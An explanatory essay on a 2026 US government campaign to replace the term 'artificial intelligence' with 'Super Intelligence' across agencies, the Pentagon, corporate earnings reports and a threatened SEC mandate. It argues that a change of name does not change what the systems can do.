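Agencies began to comply quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, said it was updating its communications. In October the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). By 3 December the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had published a statement on the "responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting", according to *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026).

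In the most prominent change, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The office got a new logo and the web address si.mil. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The Pentagon tasked it with enabling an "SI-First" military.

The Pentagon's CDAO kept the same work when it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Its existing programmes, tenders and partnerships with defence companies would continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps had told its personnel in October that SI means the same technologies as before, and that the rules on security, privacy, procurement and responsible use don't change.

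That guidance is sensible. Without it, an officer who took the name literally might dangerously give a targeting program more freedom because it was now called "super". But to follow the guidance, readers have to ignore what the word normally means.

Wiley's lawyers, writing for Mondaq, expect the immediate effects to be administrative but are more concerned about what happens if Congress adopts a new definition. Many contracts, grants and reporting rules depend on the current definition of AI, and contractors may have to check whether their obligations have changed. State laws and international standards still refer to AI, so a company could face one set of rules about AI and another about SI without knowing how far they overlap. There is little sign that other governments have adopted the new name.

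### How companies and critics responded

On the earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, switched from "AI" to "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, in Tom's Guide, attributes this to a report by the news channel CNBC.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) seems to contradict this about Microsoft. It repeats a social media post in which Yahoo Finance claimed that all three companies had replaced "AI" with "SI" in their earnings releases. Both reports could be true, because a chief executive may use a different term from the one in the company's releases. But the post doesn't quote the releases, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft changed anything, and even weaker evidence for 24/7 Wall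 St.'s claim that the shift was "coordinated".

SpaceX went furthest and now reports results for a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment, which took in $7.6 billion in the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. The segment runs its chatbot, Grok, but also rents out computing capacity. Some of the "Super Intelligence" revenue could therefore be rent from customers who use the computers to run modest programs of their own.

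Tom's Guide objects that the word suggests a chatbot knows better than its user, so people may check its answers less carefully or let it act for them. Nobody seems to have tested whether the word makes people less careful. Tom's Guide also reasonably says that before accepting the label, we should ask what a company measured, who evaluated the system, and whether the results hold outside the conditions the company chose.

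Other critics objected more to the pressure to use the word than to the word itself. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and on 27 October he promised to ban the term from "all relevant documents, and everything else". On 28 November he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and said that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

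Trump didn't explain who would have to use the term. Mike Nellis, a Democratic strategist, took him to mean everybody. Billy Binion, a reporter for *Reason* magazine, compared the demand with progressives' attempts to police language, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. This objection to forcing people to use a term would apply even if the term were accurate.

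The SEC could act only on the companies it regulates. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several ways it might get them to use the term. It could define the term and tell companies that using similar terms would mislead investors, or have its staff question companies that didn't use it. A binding rule would probably require a formal process that includes weighing costs and benefits. Companies could also sue, arguing that the government was compelling their speech.

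In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. If a rule made a company with a simple forecasting program tell investors that it used Super Intelligence, the SEC would be requiring the kind of exaggeration it normally tries to prevent.

### What usage can prove

If enough people use a word in a new way, its meaning changes. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and nobody now thinks it is a mistake to use it for a machine. If English speakers came to call all AI "superintelligence", a spam filter would be a superintelligence in the new sense, but it would be no more capable than before.

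A legal definition has a similar limit. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law because people ordinarily called them that. The ruling determined how much duty importers owed, but botanists still class the tomato as a fruit. Likewise, the order determines what federal officials write, but it doesn't show that any system surpasses a human at anything.

We can hold speakers to their own definitions. For example, Zuckerberg said in 2025 that superintelligence surpasses humans in every way, so we can ask whether Muse does. Usage can also show that a word doesn't convey what it should, as when federal guidance has to explain that a term changes nothing, or the president has to say "too super".

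The spread of "Super Intelligence" is especially weak evidence that the term is useful, because many of its users didn't choose it freely. The Marine Corps had to adopt it, and technology executives who want to stay on good terms with the White House have a reason to switch that is unrelated to accuracy. The Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* said in late November that the term had not gained acceptance. Even Musk first said "AI" at a White House event, then corrected himself.
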